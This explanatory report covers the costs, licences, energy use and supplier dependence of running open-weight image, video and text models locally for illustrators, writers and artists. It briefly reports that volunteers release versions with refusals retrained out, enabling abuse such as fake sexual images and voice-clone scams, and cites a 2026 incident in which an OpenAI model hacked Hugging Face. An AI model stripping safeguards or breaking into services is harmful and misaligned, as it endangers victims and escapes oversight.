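An illustrator with one cheap plan pays $120 to $240 a year. A film-maker who uses the top plans for pictures and video and a cheaper one for voices can pay over $200 a month. Adobe's full Creative Cloud package cost $70 a month, but much of that pays for programs such as Photoshop and Premiere, which a local model doesn't replace.

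Most plans have limits. A subscription may include a fixed number of credits, which the user spends on each clip or song, or the service may slow down or stop after heavy use. In a programming study, Jain had to rerun 16 test sessions because a subscription limit had stopped them before the model did any work.

The alternative is to pay a service for each picture. *AI Image Generation* (Ball, 2026), a guide by a developer who tested several services, puts the price in October 2026 at between a fraction of a cent and 15 cents or more per picture. The price depends on the picture's size, not its content, so a plain wooden table costs as much as a detailed oil painting of the same size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a popular model in 2025, cost 3.9 cents per picture.

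For someone who already owns a graphics card, making one more picture locally costs almost nothing. Ball's claim that running a model locally costs nothing leaves out the price of the card. A 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti now costs $850, which would pay for about 21,000 pictures from a service at 4 cents each.

### How long a card takes to cover its cost

The standard calculation is:

months to break even = extra hardware cost ÷ (monthly fee saved − monthly electricity)

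Suppose someone buys a $2,500 graphics card to replace a $50 monthly subscription. If the computer draws 500 watts for two hours a day, it uses 30 kilowatt-hours a month, which cost $4.50 at 15 cents each. The card then takes 2,500 ÷ (50 − 4.50) ≈ 55 months to cover its cost. If it replaces $200 of monthly fees instead, it takes about 13 months.

An RTX 5090 cost $2,500 in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *$1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025* (2026). At the August 2026 price of $4,900, the same sums give 108 months and 25 months.

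The next table shows the calculation for two kinds of user, both of whom already own a desktop PC that can take a new graphics card. The occasional user generates pictures for 10 hours a month and cancels a $20 plan. The heavy user works with pictures and video for 100 hours a month and cancels plans totaling $200.

| User and card | Monthly electricity | Months at launch price | Months at autumn 2026 price |
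|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional, 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti | $0.45 | 22 (card at $429) | 43 (about $850) |
| Heavy, RTX 5080 | $7 | 5 (card at $999) | 10 ($2,000) |
| Heavy, RTX 5090 | $10 | 11 (card at $1,999) | 26 ($4,900) |

The shortage has therefore roughly doubled the time to break even in every case. The heavy user can still save a good deal of money, since graphics cards stay useful for years. The RTX 3060, from 2021, can run the strongest open video model of 2026, although slowly. So a two-year wait to break even is reasonable, but nine years is too long. The occasional user's 43 months is risky, and someone who makes only 50 pictures a month at 4 cents each would need about 35 years.

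The fee saved is the most uncertain number. Many users will keep a paid plan for jobs that local models do badly, such as lettering in a picture. If the buyer of the $2,500 card replaces a $50 plan with a $20 one instead of cancelling, the fee saved falls to $30 a month, and the time to break even grows from 55 months to 98.

Someone with only a thin laptop might spend another $1,200 on a desktop to hold the card, which raises the occasional user's break-even time from 43 months to about 105. An illustrator who already owns a gaming PC, or a novelist whose laptop has enough memory, has no extra hardware cost and saves money from the first month, provided the local model is good enough to replace the paid one.

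Reselling the card can shorten the break-even time. If the heavy user sells the $4,900 card for half its price after three years, the net cost is $2,450 and the break-even time is 13 months. But people who buy during a shortage risk selling after it ends, when prices may be lower. IDC expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, which is less than two years away.

Electricity hardly affects most of these results. At German household rates of roughly 40 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, the heavy user's 68 kilowatt-hours would cost about €27 a month instead of $10. That is small compared with $200 of fees, but it would use up most of the savings from replacing a $30 plan.

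### What failed attempts cost

A service normally charges for every picture or clip, including the ones the user throws away. The useful figure is the cost of a result that the user keeps:

cost per usable result = price per attempt ÷ share of attempts kept

An illustrator who pays 4 cents per picture and keeps one in ten spends 40 cents per usable picture, or $12 for a series of 30. With a better model that costs 10 cents per picture and gets half of them right, each usable picture costs 20 cents and the series costs $6, so a model with a higher price per picture can be cheaper overall. For a professional, either total is tiny compared with the fee for the job.

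Failed attempts cost more in video. According to the Chinese news site 量子位, Sand.ai's large video model MAGI-2 costs half a yuan (about 7 cents) per second, so a five-second clip costs 35 cents. The makers of *Air Head* guessed that the ratio of generated to usable footage with early Sora was 300 to 1. At that ratio, each usable MAGI-2 clip would cost $105. The RTX 3060 would need about 22 hours to make 300 clips at low resolution, but the electricity would cost less than a dollar.

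Local models suit people who experiment a lot and can leave a machine running overnight. Their cost advantage shrinks as models follow instructions better. If one clip in 30 is usable, the paid service costs $10.50 per usable clip, and a film-maker with a deadline would probably pay that.

Some users try to cut their bills by giving routine work to a local model and having a paid model check it. Jain tested this on programming tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the supervisor. In one study, Claude alone passed all 15 trials. With a small open model doing the work, 12 passed in one set-up and 14 in another. In a second study, Claude alone passed all 45 trials, but only 12 passed when it used a small helper model.

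In both studies, Claude cost less per successful task when it did everything itself than when it used the helper. Jain left out the local computer's costs, so the real difference was larger. Programming tasks have strict pass marks, and a novelist could accept a rough summary that a programmer would have to reject. But a helper can also raise costs in other kinds of work whenever the paid model has to explain a job, read the result and then redo it.

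### The time it takes, and why people give up

For an occasional user, time can cost more than hardware. If setting up a card and its software takes 10 hours that the user could have spent earning $30 an hour, that adds $300 to the price and raises the break-even time in the table from 43 months to 59. If the set-up then needs an hour of repairs each month, the user loses $30 of working time to save less than $20 in fees and never breaks even. People who enjoy tinkering can leave this cost out.

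With apps such as LM Studio, setting up a chat model now takes minutes. Image and video work is harder to set up, and one professional in the Atelier study had already given up on ComfyUI.

Jain, an experienced programmer, kept records from July to October 2026 that show problems continuing after the first success. On one rented machine, a missing compiler made the software switch to slower code without warning. On another, the wrong graphics driver could freeze the computer. A change made for one model removed files that another needed. Machines already running kept working, so the fault appeared only when Jain set up a new machine.

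A film-maker who updates ComfyUI in the middle of a commission could run into the same problem. Keeping a copy of the working version and updating only after the job is finished avoids most of the risk.

Jain tried joining several laptops over Wi-Fi to run a model too large for any one of them, but abandoned the plan. Each restart sent the model's data across the network again, and one 8.7 GB load took about five minutes, so even small changes to the settings meant a long wait. The system was fast enough for conversation but too slow for the repeated steps of programming work.

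Long waits were also a problem on a single machine. The program typically took 69 seconds to start replying when it had to read a long session from the beginning, and it took under 3 seconds when it could reuse what it had already read.

These experiences come from one programmer, whose project was much harder than running a chat app or a standard image workflow. There is little evidence on how many creative workers try local models and then stop. The cases above suggest that people give up because the software is hard to learn, faults have no clear cause and the waits between attempts are long, and better hardware fixes only the waits.

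### Renting a card or paying a host

Someone can use open models without buying hardware by renting a graphics card in a data centre by the hour. In 2025, marketplaces such as RunPod rented out an RTX 5090 for roughly 90 cents an hour. Running the same card at home uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, so renting costs 80 cents more:

hours to break even = card price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly electricity)

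At $4,900, the card would have to be used for 4,900 ÷ 0.80 = 6,125 hours before buying it became cheaper than renting. At 10 hours a week, that would take almost 12 years. Rents may have risen with the price of cards, but even at double the 2025 rate, it would take five and a half years. The rental company can charge so little because other customers use the card for the rest of the week.

Renting works especially well for training. The illustrator with 40 drawings needed an estimated hour and a half on a DGX Spark to train a style file (a LoRA), and an RTX 5090 is faster. Even a three-hour run would cost less than $3. The illustrator could then download the file and use it on a cheaper card at home.

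The user still has to set up a rented machine, and either download the model files each time or pay to store them. At 100 megabytes a second, the smallest working set for MiniMax H3 takes about seven minutes to download. Storing it costs around $3 a month at 2025 rates. The user also has to remember to switch the machine off, because leaving it on over a weekend at 90 cents an hour costs more than $40.

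Renting a distant GPU can also be too slow for live work. Canet Sola and Guljajeva describe *Transformirror*, an installation by the artist Kyle McDonald that redraws visitors' images as they move. When McDonald tried running it on a rented RTX 4090 in Romania, the network added 70 to 74 milliseconds to each frame, and the speed fell from an expected 10 frames a second to 5.7. That delay hardly matters to an illustrator who waits several seconds for a picture, but it rules out renting for some performances.

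A simpler choice is to pay a host that runs the open model and charges for each use, so the user has nothing to install. In 2025, hosts commonly charged well under a dollar per million word-pieces for open text models of about 30 billion parameters. At that price, having a model read a 100,000-word novel once would cost less than 13 cents. A writer who does this a few times a week could not save money by buying hardware. Small image models such as FLUX.1 [schnell] cost about a third of a cent per picture.

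Users have less control with a host than on a home computer, because the host decides which models, settings and style files to support. The host also receives their work, which is a problem for anyone whose contract forbids uploading it.

### Is local use greener?

Canet Sola and Guljajeva write that small local models "consume significantly less energy" than the large ones in data centres. They cite another paper for this and took no measurements of their own. The claim is true only for some comparisons.

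In May 2025, MIT Technology Review and researchers from the University of Michigan and Hugging Face measured the energy open models use on data-centre hardware. They doubled the graphics cards' energy use to allow for cooling and other equipment. Google published a figure for its Gemini apps in August 2025. The home figures below are estimates based on the speeds given earlier, each card's rated power and 100 watts for the rest of the computer. They are probably a little high for text, which doesn't always use a card's full power.

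| Task | Where it runs | Energy, in watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, FLUX 3 Image Klein | Home, RTX 5090 (4 seconds) | 0.75 |
| Picture, FLUX 3 Image Klein | Home, RTX 4070 (8.9 seconds) | 0.74 |
| Picture, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Data centre | 0.63 |
| 300-word reply, Qwen4-35B-A3B | Home, RTX 3090 | 0.39 |
| Typical reply, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | Data centre | 0.03 |
| Typical reply, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters | Data centre | 1.9 |
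| Median text prompt, Gemini apps | Google's data centres | 0.24 |

Generating pictures uses about the same energy at home as in a data centre, although the models compared differ. For text, a small model in a data centre uses roughly a tenth of the energy of a small model on a gaming card. This is because a home computer reads the weights from memory for one person at a time, while a data-centre card reads them once for many people's requests, so they share the energy used.

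If a laptop draws 30 watts and writes 25 word-pieces a second, a 300-word reply takes 16 seconds and uses 0.13 watt-hours. That is less than the median Gemini prompt uses and far less than the largest Llama model uses. A writer who replaces a huge model with a small one on a laptop therefore probably saves energy, but running a small model on a gaming PC probably uses more energy than a host would use for the same model.

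Energy use can depend much more on the model and settings than on where the model runs. In the 2025 measurements, one open video model used about 940 watt-hours for a five-second clip. On the RTX 3060, H3 uses about 19 watt-hours for a low-resolution clip of the same length.

A home computer also uses electricity while idle. A desktop that draws 70 watts while it waits for work uses 560 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, as much as making about 750 pictures. Switching it off between sessions saves more energy than choosing a more efficient model.

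Manufacturing a computer can emit more carbon than running models on it. Computer makers estimate that producing a laptop typically emits around 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide or more. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that equals the emissions from 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to make more than 650,000 pictures at home. Using a computer one already owns is therefore the lowest-carbon way to work locally. Buying a new machine to save energy makes little sense, because no illustrator will make enough pictures for the savings to offset the emissions from building it.

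## How independent of large firms does an open model make its user?

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw, change or reprice a copy the user has downloaded. But the user still depends on large firms for newer versions, for graphics cards and, under some licences, for permission to sell work made with the model.

### The case from interactive art

Canet Sola and Guljajeva make the fullest argument for this kind of independence, in writing about interactive art. An illustrator needs a model only until the picture is finished, but an installation needs it every time a visitor walks in, and a museum may want to show the piece again ten years later. If the installation calls a paid service, it stops working when the provider retires the model, changes how programs connect to it or bans the subject, or when the gallery's internet connection fails.

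A local model avoids these problems and keeps pictures of the visitors on the artist's own machine. The artist can also retrain it or connect it to cameras and sensors.

Works that respond to movement need speed too. A faster card would have done little for Kyle McDonald's *Transformirror*, the installation that slowed down on a rented machine in Romania, because the network delay would have stayed the same:

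frames per second = 1,000 ÷ (milliseconds to make a picture + milliseconds on the network)

Making a picture took about 100 milliseconds, so a graphics card in the same room could produce 10 frames a second. The network added up to 74 milliseconds, which could slow a remote card to about 5.7 frames a second. A card twice as fast would produce 20 frames a second locally, but only about 8 remotely at that delay.

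Other examples in the paper are about how long a work can last. In Lauren Lee McCarthy's *What do you want me to say?* (2021), a clone of the artist's voice repeats whatever visitors tell it to say. A festival in Lisbon showed the work again in 2025, which Canet Sola and Guljajeva think would have been difficult without an open model. The Berlin painter Roman Lipski developed a tool called Muse with the programmer Florian Dohmann in 2016. Its grid of knobs mixes several small models, each trained on Lipski's earlier paintings. The model type, pix2pix, is long out of date, and a commercial provider would probably have retired it years ago.

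Artists can also change a model to suit one work. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst fine-tuned an image model for *xhairymutantx* (2024), in which the public generates pictures of a character based on Herndon. They hope these pictures will end up in the training data of later models and change how those models depict Herndon.

Canet Sola and Guljajeva support their argument with nine artworks and artists' practices, three of them their own. They did not survey artists or count failed works, and none of the nine examples is a work that stopped running because a provider withdrew a model. They acknowledge that an artist using local models has to buy the hardware, set everything up and do the maintenance that a provider would otherwise do, and that a software update can break a working installation.

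### What OpenAI has withdrawn

The paper's main example of a withdrawn model is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model from 2022. In May 2026, OpenAI removed it and DALL-E 3 from its API, which other companies pay to use in their own programs. ChatGPT users lost DALL-E on 30 August, and Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI told them to download their old pictures first.

These are the API shutdowns that matter most to creative workers, from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same list:

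| Model | Used for | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | Pictures | 14 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| Sora 2 | Video | 24 March 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| GPT Image 1 | Pictures | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Pictures | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini | Text | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT Image 2 | Pictures | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
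| Whisper, hosted version | Transcription | 26 August 2026 | 26 February 2027 |

OpenAI released GPT Image 2 in April 2026, so it will have been available for less than ten months when it shuts down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down most models and at least three months' notice for image models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown.

OpenAI suggests a replacement for everything in the table except Sora 2. The Sora app had already closed on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a cutback on "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity.

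Being forced to switch to a newer model is usually harmless for someone who makes single pictures, because the newer model is better. But it is a problem for an illustrator halfway through a series of 30, because the new model will draw the main character differently.

Whisper shows the difference between hosted and downloaded models most clearly, because it exists in both forms. A program that sends recordings to OpenAI's hosted version will stop working in February 2027, but the copy Cory Doctorow downloaded to his laptop will continue to transcribe podcasts.

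The shutdowns also affect personal models, because a fine-tuned version of an OpenAI model stops working on the same day as the model it was built from. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 authors, and a novelist who had copied their method would lose the result by 14 January 2027. The communication aid in *I, Robot?*, which uses GPT-4.1-mini to speak in its author's manner, has the same deadline. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January, so these users cannot simply train a replacement there.

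Governments, too, can interrupt access to a hosted model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. The model was back on the market by August.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, raised the peak-hour price of its hosted V4-Pro text model by 350 per cent but kept the model free to download, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The model is too big for a home computer, but because DeepSeek published the weights, customers can move to another company that hosts it, which customers of a proprietary system can't do.

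### Freedom from content rules

Hosted services often refuse nudity, pictures of public figures and politically sensitive subjects. These refusals can block serious work, such as a satirical film about a president or an exhibition about war crimes. In SuperCLUE's October test, two leading video services scored zero on some tasks partly because they would not show real people. Canet Sola and Guljajeva also want artists to be able to misuse technology deliberately, or to "pervert technological correctness", a phrase they borrow from the artist Rafael Lozano-Hemmer.

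No company checks each request to a local model, but the model's training still limits what it will produce. A developer can leave nude pictures out of an image model's training data or train a text model to refuse certain questions. Chinese text models have often repeated the Chinese government's position on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen killings, even when they run offline. Users can undo many of these limits with further training, and volunteers publish versions with the refusals removed.

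The freedom that open models give creative workers also helps people who want to make sexual pictures of a classmate, imitate a relative's voice to ask for money or flood a site with faked news footage. A hosted service can refuse the request, close the account and pass its records to the police. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that anyone can retrain an open model to do what its developer trained it not to do, and that nobody can recall the copies. The law still applies to the person who makes the picture, but the police have to find that person without a provider's records.

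Artists are among the likely victims of misuse, because a cloned voice or an imitated drawing style can damage a career. Canet Sola and Guljajeva treat content rules almost entirely as censorship and don't discuss this risk. Their point about artistic freedom is sound, but the rules may still do some good.

### What the licences allow

A model's licence governs copying, running and altering the weights. Permission to sell the pictures or text the model produces, which licences call outputs, is a separate matter. No licence can settle whether anyone owns the copyright in an output. The US Copyright Office took the view in 2025 that a prompt alone doesn't make someone the author of a picture.

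Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT are the simplest. They allow commercial use of the model, and the developer makes no claim on the outputs. Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable, so if Alibaba kept its next Qwen model closed, people could still use the ones already released under that licence for paid work.

| Model | Licence | Meaning for a freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, Qwen3.8-27B, FLUX.1 [schnell] | Apache 2.0 | Any paid work |
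| FLUX.1 [dev], FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Non-commercial | Private use; paid work is doubtful without a further licence |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs' own "FLUX Kommunity License" | Check the terms before taking a commission |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax's own | Users in the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US must apply first |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Research and evaluation | Testing, not commissions |
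| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI's own | No extra conditions for a freelancer; large hosting companies must negotiate |

Nvidia got its best score on GenEval, a test of how well pictures match their prompts, by combining Nemotron-Labs-Image with an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 (Kowalski, *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron-Labs-Image Weights for Research*, 2026).

A licence can be hard to apply, as with FLUX.1 [dev]. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* limits the model to "non-commercial and non-production use", but the model's download page says that people may use the outputs commercially, as the licence describes. Canet Sola and Guljajeva write that the licence prohibits all commercial use. In *Commercial?*, a question on the download page, MichaelBarryUK asked whether commercial use was allowed. The user's own reading was that offering the model as a service is commercial, while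 selling pictures made with it is fine. Black Forest Labs replied by pointing to the licence and closed the discussion.

The licence for a later Black Forest Labs model, FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, defines non-commercial use more closely. It excludes any revenue-generating activity and any use that involves or affects end users. An illustrator who runs the model to fulfil a paid commission seems to fall under the first exclusion, and an artist who lets gallery visitors play with it seems to fall under the second, even if entry is free. The licence also does not count a fine-tuned model as an output, so even a style file trained on an illustrator's own drawings is subject to the restrictions on the model.

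Black Forest Labs also sells commercial licences. Its *Overview & Pricing* states that a subscriber can use a [dev] model and its outputs commercially, which suggests that the free licence doesn't fully cover the outputs. In 2025, prices started at $999 a month for one such model, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context [dev]*. That is about $12,000 a year, compared with $120 to $240 for a cheap subscription to a hosted image service.

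Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require customers to report how much they use the model and, when the licence ends, to delete it and everything derived from it, including LoRA files. The company can't delete the files from a customer's computer, but a designer who obeys the contract loses the model much as they would if a subscription were cancelled. Downloading a model therefore doesn't always secure the right to keep using it.

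Black Forest Labs is unlikely to pursue an illustrator over one book cover. Clients pose the greater risk, because many contracts require freelancers to promise that they had the right to make and deliver the work. For paid work, a model under Apache 2.0 is the safest choice.

### Who pays for open models

Few creative workers could train a model like these from scratch, so they depend on organisations that release one. The main suppliers are large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, large American ones such as Meta, Google and Nvidia, and start-ups funded by investors. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight.

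Black Forest Labs is typical of the start-ups. It has raised more than $450 million and sells its technology to Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Sacra's *Black Forest Labs* values the contract with Meta at $140 million and lists Nvidia among the investors. An illustrator who runs one of its free FLUX models at home is therefore using a product that large firms helped pay for.

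Companies that release open models can make later releases less open, and several have. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* lists examples from the first months of 2026. Meta, whose Llama models had made open weights popular, kept its new Muse Spark model closed. Alibaba released some models first, or only, through its paid service. Mistral restricted commercial use of some models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, required large businesses using its K2.6 model to display the model's name in their products.

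Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model if the company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in a year. Huxiu explains that running open models for other people has become a large business, and the developer earns nothing when a cloud company runs its model for paying customers. The threshold counts all revenue, so a cloud company that earns billions needs an agreement before it starts selling access, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling access to models does not. Alibaba set a similar condition for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max.

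Freelancers are far below these thresholds, and companies that use K3 internally are exempt. But a writer who uses a large open model through a host may indirectly pay for the host's agreement.

Companies have both tightened and loosened access to their models since spring. MiniMax banned commercial use of its M2.7 text model, then allowed companies with revenue under $20 million to use M3 commercially. Meta changed course in October, when it released a closed model called Muse Wonder and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). That model has 816 billion parameters and needs two Mac Studios, so few creative workers will run it.

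Small models have stayed more open than large ones. Alibaba kept the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 but restricted the largest version. Huxiu reports that developers use small free models to attract people to their other products. Black Forest Labs does something similar with image models. It published the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein in October, but according to *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), from 3 December, it offers its newest and strongest model through its paid service and licenses the weights to companies. This pattern helps people who work on home computers for as long as giving away small models brings in customers.

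If firms stopped releasing open models, users would keep the ones they had, but those would soon be outdated. Arena's scores imply that viewers would choose a clip from the best open video model of December 2026 over one from the best of March about 83 per cent of the time. A film-maker left with the March model would therefore lose most comparisons with people using newer ones. A short-story writer would be less affected, because small text models already do many supporting jobs well.

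Government restrictions could also cut off the supply of open models. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and Nvidia organised an open letter against either measure. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence became a news story, and that Anthropic did not sign. According to Mozilla, the government decided against a ban. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. Nvidia, for example, benefits from open models because people who run their own models buy its cards.

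Chinese models are the most exposed to political restrictions. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the practice a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

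These are recommendations, and none of them covers a novelist using Qwen at home, where the model sends nothing to China. But a studio that makes exhibition films for a federal museum could be barred from using Chinese models. It would then lose Qwen-Image-2.1, MiniMax H3 and Qwen4-35B-A3B, which are among the strongest models that a home computer can run.

### Graphics cards, download sites and ComfyUI

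Most image and video work at home runs best on Nvidia cards. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 Image Klein on Nvidia machines, prepared the model's smaller versions with Nvidia's support and published speeds that Nvidia had measured. Nvidia also owns part of Black Forest Labs.

People who use alternatives to Nvidia hardware wait longer for fixes. ComfyUI's 2 December release fixed a crash affecting the video model Wan 2.2 on Apple computers, according to Local Model Watch. A November release dropped support for DirectML, a Microsoft technology that lets Windows programs use graphics cards from any maker. AMD owners can use AMD's own software instead, though it doesn't support every card.

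Dependence on Nvidia differs from dependence on a subscription because Nvidia can't raise the price of a card that someone already owns, though it can charge a new buyer $4,900 for an RTX 5090. New software will eventually stop supporting the old card, but an owner who needs only today's models can keep using the old software.

Users of open models also depend on download sites. They get nearly all of these models from Hugging Face, whose investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. To download Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, a user has to log in, share contact details and accept both the licence and a list of forbidden uses. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the standard copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models. Programs that automatically fetched this copy stopped working until users pointed them to another one.

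In 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, the main site for image models and style files made by volunteers, to remove files that imitate real people. It later blocked UK visitors because of the country's online safety law. Security is also a risk. Artzi mentions a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face.

Users can protect themselves by keeping their own copies of the models. A language model (35 GB), MiniMax H3's smallest working set (42.5 GB), FLUX 3 Image Klein's generator (11.2 GB) and Whisper (3 GB) together take up about 92 GB, which fits on a cheap external drive. The drive should also hold the program that runs the models, because an old model is little use without software that can open it, along with the workflows and a copy of each licence.

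ComfyUI is free software under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, so the company behind it can't take existing versions away. But the company also sells Comfy Cloud, which runs workflows on its servers, and some of the program's boxes send work to paid services. A user might download someone's workflow thinking it runs locally, then find that one step needs a paid account. That step will also fail when the provider retires its model. A user can check for such steps by disconnecting the computer from the internet and running the whole workflow.

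### Paul Freeman's software in Calgary

In summer 2026 the artist Paul Freeman spent ten weeks as Creative in Residence at Calgary's Central Library, where he made a very large surreal picture of insects. His software runs on a Mac Studio and generates variations of one area of the picture at a time. He then adjusts the results in Photoshop. Before the residency, he had never opened a Terminal window, where programmers type commands. According to Heer's *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production* (2026), Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the program on Freeman's instructions, with a little help from ChatGPT.

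The library had advertised for a resident who would use AI "ethically as a collaborative partner". Nearly 3,000 people signed a petition against the programme, and the mayor called it a "terrible idea". Many of the objections were about training AI on artists' work without their consent, and running the software locally doesn't resolve them.

Freeman's method is older than the technology. In the 1990s he made collages on photocopiers, divided them into a grid and repeatedly enlarged each part until the result filled a wall. He welcomed the marks the machines left and found that older copiers worked best. For the library, he divided a small image into four and expanded each part in stages, keeping the odd details the process produced. An artist who values a particular machine's faults has a strong reason to keep an old model rather than accept automatic upgrades.

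Freeman owns the program and can change it without a software company's permission, but he depended on two large companies to create it and on Apple and Adobe to use it. If Claude disappeared, the program would still open, but he would need another coding assistant or a programmer to repair it if a Photoshop update broke it. Judging by Jain's programming tests, a small local model might not be able to make the repair.

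Whether Freeman can make the pictures independently also depends on which image model the program calls. With an open-weight model on the Mac Studio, Freeman could go on making insect pictures for as long as the computer works. If the program called a paid image service instead, it would only be a custom interface to a model that someone else runs.

A proprietary assistant can write a simple tool for one artist in a few days, and the artist can then use the tool without the assistant. This arrangement will probably become common, because it solves the problem that made people give up on ComfyUI. The artist depends heavily on the assistant while the tool is being built but only lightly afterwards, provided the artist keeps the code and installation notes.

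### Publicly funded and non-profit models

One proposed remedy is for governments or charities to pay for models that no company can close. One example is BLOOM, released in 2022. More than 1,000 researchers worked on it, training it on a French public supercomputer with computing time worth about €3 million. It was one of the first very large models that anyone could download, but newer models soon outperformed it, and it is too big to run on a gaming graphics card.

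A Swiss public consortium released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training code and data documentation. The programme behind it had about 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million chip-hours on a national supercomputer. At $2 an hour, the chip-hours would have cost roughly another $20 million. Apertus comes in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the smaller one can run on a laptop because it takes up 4 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter. Its makers trained it on more than 1,000 languages, but at its release it was roughly level with Meta's Llama 3 from the year before, so it suits a Romansh translator better than a novelist who wants the strongest draft.

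The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the weights, training data and code for its Olmo models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation gave it $75 million and Nvidia gave it $77 million to build open models for science. Later that year, its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card when quantized to 4 bits, did well against other models of its size. In Europe, the OpenEuroLLM project is building text models for European languages with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million.

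The Swiss, Seattle and European budgets total about $220 million, less than half of what Black Forest Labs has raised. These projects do not end the dependence on Nvidia either, because the Swiss supercomputer uses Nvidia chips and half of the Seattle money comes from the company.

These projects are still much more open than most company releases. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models in August 2026, and none came with enough information about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. With full documentation, another institution can rebuild or continue a model if its maker stops, which it could not do with the weights alone. Creative workers can also check what data the model was trained on.

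Illustrators and film-makers depend on companies more than writers do, because the large public programmes have built mainly language models, and none has produced an image or video model that competes with FLUX or MiniMax H3. Public funders could start with smaller jobs that companies neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them.

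Better tools might make more people independent of large firms than another large model would. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named the cost of computing as a challenge in using open models, 24 per cent maintenance, and 23 per cent installing and running them. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Most creative workers have less technical help than these developers, so set-up and maintenance probably hold them back even more. Paying people to keep ComfyUI stable, test it on AMD and Apple machines and preserve old versions would cost far less than training a model.

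## Can creative workers use open models without using other people's work unasked?

They can, but only with a few models, most of which are years behind the best. Running a model locally keeps the user's own drawings and drafts private, but most open-weight models were still trained partly on work collected without asking the people who made it.

Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the web. A German non-profit compiled the list automatically, without contacting the photographers and illustrators. The sources of newer models are harder to trace because companies such as Black Forest Labs and Alibaba don't publish their training pictures. Authors showed in court that Meta had used pirated books to train Llama.

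Spawning, a company that the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst co-founded, built a register where people could withdraw their pictures from future training. By March 2023 it had collected 80 million withdrawals for the next version of Stable Diffusion, equal to 1.4 per cent of LAION-5B. Artists can use the register only if they know it exists, and a withdrawal has no effect on models people have already downloaded.

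### The protest in Calgary

The objection that AI uses other people's work unasked drove much of the protest in 2026 against the Calgary library's residency for an artist working with AI. Nearly 3,000 people signed a petition asking the library to halt the programme until it had consulted local artists, one of whom called it a "slap in the face". The mayor, whose city provides over 80 per cent of the library's money, called the residency a "terrible idea" and wanted more attention to "organic" arts and culture.

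Heer attended a public discussion that the library held weeks after applications closed. Panellists and audience members kept returning to the word "consent". Heer connects this with a wider frustration at technology that companies impose on people, including thermostats that need software updates.

Some artists would object to image models even if every picture in the training data had been paid for. Anti-Entropics' *Against Abstinence And Image Gen* (2026), an essay by a digital artist who works as a software engineer, calls image and video models an "abhorrent scourge". It argues that factory production can be good enough for a coat, which only has to keep its wearer warm, but that people judge a picture almost entirely on how it looks. A model blends past pictures, and the artist thinks the blending always shows, in waxy faces and overly perfect lighting that viewers now associate with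 the far right. The essay treats AI-written code differently, because code is usually a tool for making art and the artist's intentions still shape the work.

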